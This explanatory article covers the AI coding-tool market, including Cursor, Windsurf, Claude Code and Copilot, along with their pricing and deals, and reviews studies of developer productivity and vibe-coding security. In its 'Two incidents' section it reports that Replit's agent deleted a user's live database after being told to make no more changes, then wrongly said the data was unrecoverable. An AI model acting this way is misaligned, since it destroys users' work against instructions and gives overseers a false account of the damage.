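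Rivals soon had the same model. GitHub announced on 29 October 2024 that Copilot users could choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beginning with its chat feature. Copilot's ARR rose from about $400 million that November to reportedly a little over $500 million the following June, while Cursor's rose nearly eightfold. Access to Sonnet was evidently not enough to produce growth like Cursor's. But Copilot didn't get a comparable agent into general release until spring 2025, so this comparison doesn't show how much of Cursor's growth came from its agent and how much from the rest of the editor.

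Windsurf is a closer match to Cursor, with the same model and an agent that came out slightly earlier. Its ARR was $82 million in July 2025, about a sixth of Cursor's. Merely having an agent can't explain that gap either. Cursor had a large head start in paying users, and developers may have liked it better.

Claude Code's success weakens the case for the editor's importance. It launched as a command-line program with no editor, and Anthropic reported that it reached $1 billion of annualized revenue in November 2025, six months after general release and the same month as Cursor's announcement. Developers evidently didn't need a special editor to start paying for an agent. But Claude Code also has a scaffold, which Anthropic could design alongside the model.

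Revenue can't settle this because customers paid one price for the model and editor together. To isolate the model's effect, one would have to randomly assign different models to users of the same editor and see who was still paying some months later. Cursor's A/B tests were a step in that direction, but the company didn't publish the results. To isolate the editor's effect, one would have to compare two editors with the same model and price, among people who had used neither before. Even perfect data might not yield a percentage for each, because the agent needs a capable model to finish the job and the editor's software to open files.

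Most likely, Sonnet let everyone with access to it build agents good enough to sell, and Cursor's product and early start explain why it gained more than Copilot or Windsurf.

### Anthropic as supplier and competitor

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, five days after Cursor made its agent the default, and opened Claude Code to everyone in May. Cursor was now buying its best-known model from a company that sold a competing agent to the same developers. Anthropic could set its own margin on that agent, while Cursor had to pay Anthropic for every token. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, denied that the two companies were competing and said he expected to work with Cursor for a long time.

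Windsurf's dependence on Anthropic's models became a problem in 2025. The company had started in 2021 as Exafunction, later became Codeium, and renamed itself Windsurf after its editor in April 2025. On 6 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, Windsurf did not get direct access to it. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, including 3.5 Sonnet, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and ended free users' access to the models.

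Kaplan explained the decision two days later. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Both reasons are plausible and both apply to Windsurf, but the sale must have mattered more, since Cursor kept its access.

The sale to OpenAI never happened, although SiliconANGLE described it as complete on 5 June. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July. On 11 July, Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and to license Windsurf's technology. It took no stake in the company, and most of the employees stayed behind. Three days later Cognition, the maker of an agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, with its editor, brand, customers and remaining staff. Cognition announced at the same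 time that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. In April 2026 it added Devin to the editor in Windsurf 2.0, according to Product Hunt's *Windsurf* page.

### Cursor's price change

Cursor had trouble with costs that summer. Its $20 Pro plan had included 500 requests a month, which worked when each request produced roughly one answer. But an agent sends the growing context back to the model at every round. If a request took 25 rounds of 20,000 tokens each, the input alone would cost $1.50 at Sonnet's list price of $3 per million tokens, before any discount for repeated text. Fourteen such requests would cost more than the monthly subscription.

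On 16 June 2025, Cursor switched Pro from "request limits to compute limits" and added a $200 plan with 20 times the usage. Willison noted that the changes "confused a lot of people". Pro now came with $20 of model use at the suppliers' prices. Cursor estimated that this would cover about 225 typical requests to Claude Sonnet 4, less than half the old allowance. Some customers ran out within days and received charges they hadn't expected. On 4 July, Cursor apologized for its communication and offered refunds for unexpected charges since the change, but it kept the new system.

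Under the flat price, customers could ignore what each request cost because Cursor paid the difference. The new plan passed the suppliers' prices on to customers. This made Cursor easier to compare with Claude Code, which Anthropic included in its own $20 subscription.

### Cursor's own models and the sale to SpaceX

Both companies tried to depend less on their model suppliers. Windsurf released its own models in May 2025. Cursor followed on 29 October with a model for which it reused the name Composer, and which Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) presented as a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. A 2026 version, Composer 2.5, came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent tests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but was faster and cheaper than comparable models.

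Training better models takes far more computing power than a maker of code editors normally has. SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI business, had plenty of computing power but few business customers. In April 2026 it announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies to work together. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reported in June, a week after SpaceX's shares began trading, that SpaceX had chosen to buy. Sacra describes the purchase as all-stock. The price was about twice Cursor's valuation the previous November.

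The deal closed on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor kept its name. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that Cursor bought another start-up the day before. Cursor cited Grok 4.6, Musk's latest model and a competitor to Claude, as an early example of what the two companies could build together.

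## Studies of developers using Cursor and of code accepted unread

Cursor's sales show that developers thought it was worth paying for, but not that it saved them time. The nonprofit METR tested this in a trial between February and June 2025. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

### METR's randomized trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their normal work on open-source projects. The programmers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

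Each developer listed bugs and features they meant to work on and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed, and reported how long each had taken, including any changes reviewers requested.

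The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or pull requests lack this safeguard, because a developer using AI may write more lines for the same feature or split it into more pull requests.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

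The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, or 61 to 83 minutes for the 60-minute task. The size of the slowdown is therefore very uncertain, but a 20% time saving is far outside the interval. The raw averages differed by 34%. METR's estimate is lower because it adjusts for the tasks with AI allowed, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

### Why were they slower?

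METR examined 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and surveys. It found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing conclusive about the other ten. It warns against relying much on any one of these findings, because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

Four of the five likely causes are that the developers already knew their projects well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Someone who has maintained a sign-up form for five years knows which three files to change to add a phone number, and may be able to make the change faster than they could request it and check the diff. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. In the recordings, they spent less of their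 time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it.

The fifth cause was overoptimism about AI. The developers could have done any task by hand, so they would have lost little time if they had known when AI wouldn't help. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would be long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but using AI barely changed their view of how much time it saved. Some found that working with AI took less effort and may have accepted a slower pace for that reason, though that wouldn't explain why they thought they were faster.

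METR found little support for several ways the experiment itself could have produced the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause. METR found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings, and other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown.

Sixteen developers are too few to represent programmers in general. The small sample matters less for the comparison between working with and without AI, because each developer had some tasks of each kind. The trial also provides little evidence about work on unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues accept this, and note that their result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects, the kind for which Karpathy recommended vibe coding.

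The effect of the developers' lack of practice is harder to assess. Only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the one developer with more than 50 hours of previous Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI. Willison thought the trial had mainly measured the learning curve. METR's data offer some evidence against this, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. But if the benefit appears only after 50 hours, only one developer in the trial could have shown it, and that developer may have been unusual in other ways.

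### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that when AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

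METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Several also had trouble estimating how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

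The missing tasks are probably those on which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true saving was larger than it measured. That seems likely, but developers' unwillingness to work without AI is weak evidence that it makes them faster, because the developers in the first trial were also convinced that it helped them.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

METR timed single tasks, but a tool might affect a whole project differently over several months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it.

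Cursor lets developers save standing instructions for its AI in a project file called ".cursorrules" or a folder called ".cursor". The researchers used the date when either first appeared in a project's history as the date it adopted Cursor. For most of the 806 projects, this was between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched these projects with others in the same programming language that had shown similar activity and growth over the previous six months.

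Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the projects that adopted Cursor. Suppose one project added 1,000 lines a month before adopting Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects went from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect is (1,500 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000), or 300 lines a month. The study by He and colleagues used a more elaborate version, in which a statistical model predicts what each project would have done without Cursor. Both versions assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Their trends before adoption did not differ significantly, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

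Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month after adoption, but the gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over all months after adoption, lines added were up 29%, while the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not change significantly.

The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, rose by 30%. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 41%. Both are totals for the whole project, so they usually rise as a project grows. When He and colleagues adjusted for changes in project size in a separate analysis, the effect on warnings disappeared and complexity was only 9% higher than expected. Cursor's users were therefore mostly producing more code, with the usual number of warnings for its size and somewhat more complexity.

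More complicated code is slower to change, which might explain why the early gain faded. But the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out that gain. They think many developers probably tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. The number of lines added stayed higher in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, which fits this explanation.

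The configuration file shows only that somebody set Cursor up, not how much the team used it or which model they chose. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, or used Cursor without such a file, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. Timing could also explain part of the first month's jump, because a team may install Cursor when it is about to build something big and would have added more lines that month anyway.

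### More merged changes in companies

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago reported a more favorable result in a 2025 working paper, *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. After Cursor made its agent the default in February 2025, the number of changes the first group merged each week rose by 39% relative to the second group. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise significantly over the next six months.

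The comparison group had only eight organizations, so one unusual company could shift the result noticeably. Reversals are also a crude measure of quality, because a team can keep a badly written feature for years if it works. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, who called the findings encouraging but said that no single measure could yet determine the economic effect. Cursor had an interest in the result, and it worked with Sarkar on a later study, as Melas-Kyriazi writes in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*.

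| Study | Who used AI | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers on projects they knew well | The same developers without AI | Time per task | 19% longer |
| He and colleagues | 806 open-source projects, half with three contributors or fewer | Similar projects with no sign of Cursor | Lines added per month | 29% more on average, with the gain confined to the first two months |
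| Sarkar | 24 organizations with Cursor | 8 organizations without it | Changes merged per week | 39% more |

These results can all be correct. In METR's trial, developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, but they also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast. An organization can also merge more changes without finishing each one faster if its developers start more tasks, divide them into smaller pieces or let an agent work on one while they do another.

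Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. After developers adopted agents that worked alongside them, such as Claude Code, their lines of code rose by 741%, their pull requests by 65% and their software releases by 20%. The measured increase therefore depends heavily on the outcome chosen, and releases are the closest of the three to how much software reaches users. The researchers' explanation for the gap is that people still have to review the code and prepare each release, and AI speeds up those steps much less.

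The studies also covered different kinds of people. METR chose programmers who already knew their code, so the AI had little to explain to them. The organizations Sarkar studied included people new to programming work, such as designers, who accepted code from Cursor's agent 14% more often than engineers did. The agent may have suited the designers' tasks, or they may have been less able to spot its mistakes.

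### A security test for code that nobody reads

None of these studies isolates vibe coding in the narrow sense, where nobody reads the code. The developers in METR's study rejected or reworked much of what the AI produced, and other maintainers then usually reviewed the result. He et al. could not tell which developers had read which code.

A benchmark called SusVibes comes closer, because an agent gets a request for a feature and nobody checks its code before the tests run. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it from 186 cases in which human programmers had written a feature with a security hole and somebody had later fixed the hole. For each case, they went back to the version before the fix and had an AI remove the feature and write a request to build it again. The request describes what the feature should do but gives no security advice.

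In one task, the agent has to write a function that copies a code project from another address. A safe version must refuse certain dangerous options, but a version without that check still copies projects correctly. One set of tests therefore checks whether the feature works, and a second checks for the original security hole. According to Zhao and colleagues, a task qualified only if the old human code passed the first set and failed the second.

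The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the 186 tasks (about 106), but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% (about 22). Roughly four in five of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw. Across 12 combinations of model and scaffold, the average share of tasks with working and secure code was below 10%. Telling the agent which kind of weakness to avoid improved security by about three percentage points, but reduced the share of working solutions by as much as seven.

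A vibe coder who tried these features would have found that about 106 of them worked, and would have seen no sign that most of those were unsafe. The figures can't be applied to ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately chose features that programmers had originally written insecurely, so the original code failed every security test. The benchmark shows that agents often repeat such mistakes, but it doesn't show that they make more of them than people do.

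Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025, after the models in METR's trial, and much stronger models have followed. Endor Labs, which sells security software, extended the benchmark to other agents and found vulnerabilities in about 83% of the code those agents wrote. The company's commercial interest is a reason for some caution, but its figure is close to the university researchers' figure.

### Two incidents

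In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

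The damage came from a command the agent ran, so reading the code more carefully might not have helped. Replit then limited the agent's access, which would have helped had it been done earlier.

The other case, which became public that May, involved Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, a competitor, checked 1,645 apps made with it. In 170 of them (about 10%), missing or weak access rules let strangers read data such as names and email addresses. Lovable replied that customers were responsible for protecting their apps' data. A customer who couldn't read code was unlikely to notice the problem, because a sign-up form, for example, would work normally even if anyone who knew how to query the database could download every phone number entered in it.

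A single case such as Lemkin's can show that a failure is possible, how it happened and how much harm it did, and his was enough to show Replit what to fix. It can't show how often agents delete databases, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and people rarely publicize those. Palmer's check is more informative because it has a denominator, but it covers only one kind of flaw on one service. It also has no comparison with similar apps written by people, so it can't show how much of the risk came from vibe coding.

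### Karpathy on the agents of 2025

In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", though he added that there were a number of asterisks. He credited the newer models' higher quality and their ability to keep going through long tasks. As an example, he described a dashboard for analyzing video that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain-English request, which he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

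METR's first trial and the studies by Sarkar and by He and colleagues all used data from before that December, so they can't show whether agents improved as sharply as Karpathy described. For the earlier tools, "didn't work" is too strong if it means they were useless, since Cursor's agent was followed by a 39% rise in merged changes and Karpathy himself had built MenuGen with it. The phrase is more reasonable if it means they couldn't complete a long task on their own. METR's trial is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much time AI saved them, including Karpathy's, but it is much easier to tell whether an agent finished the job.
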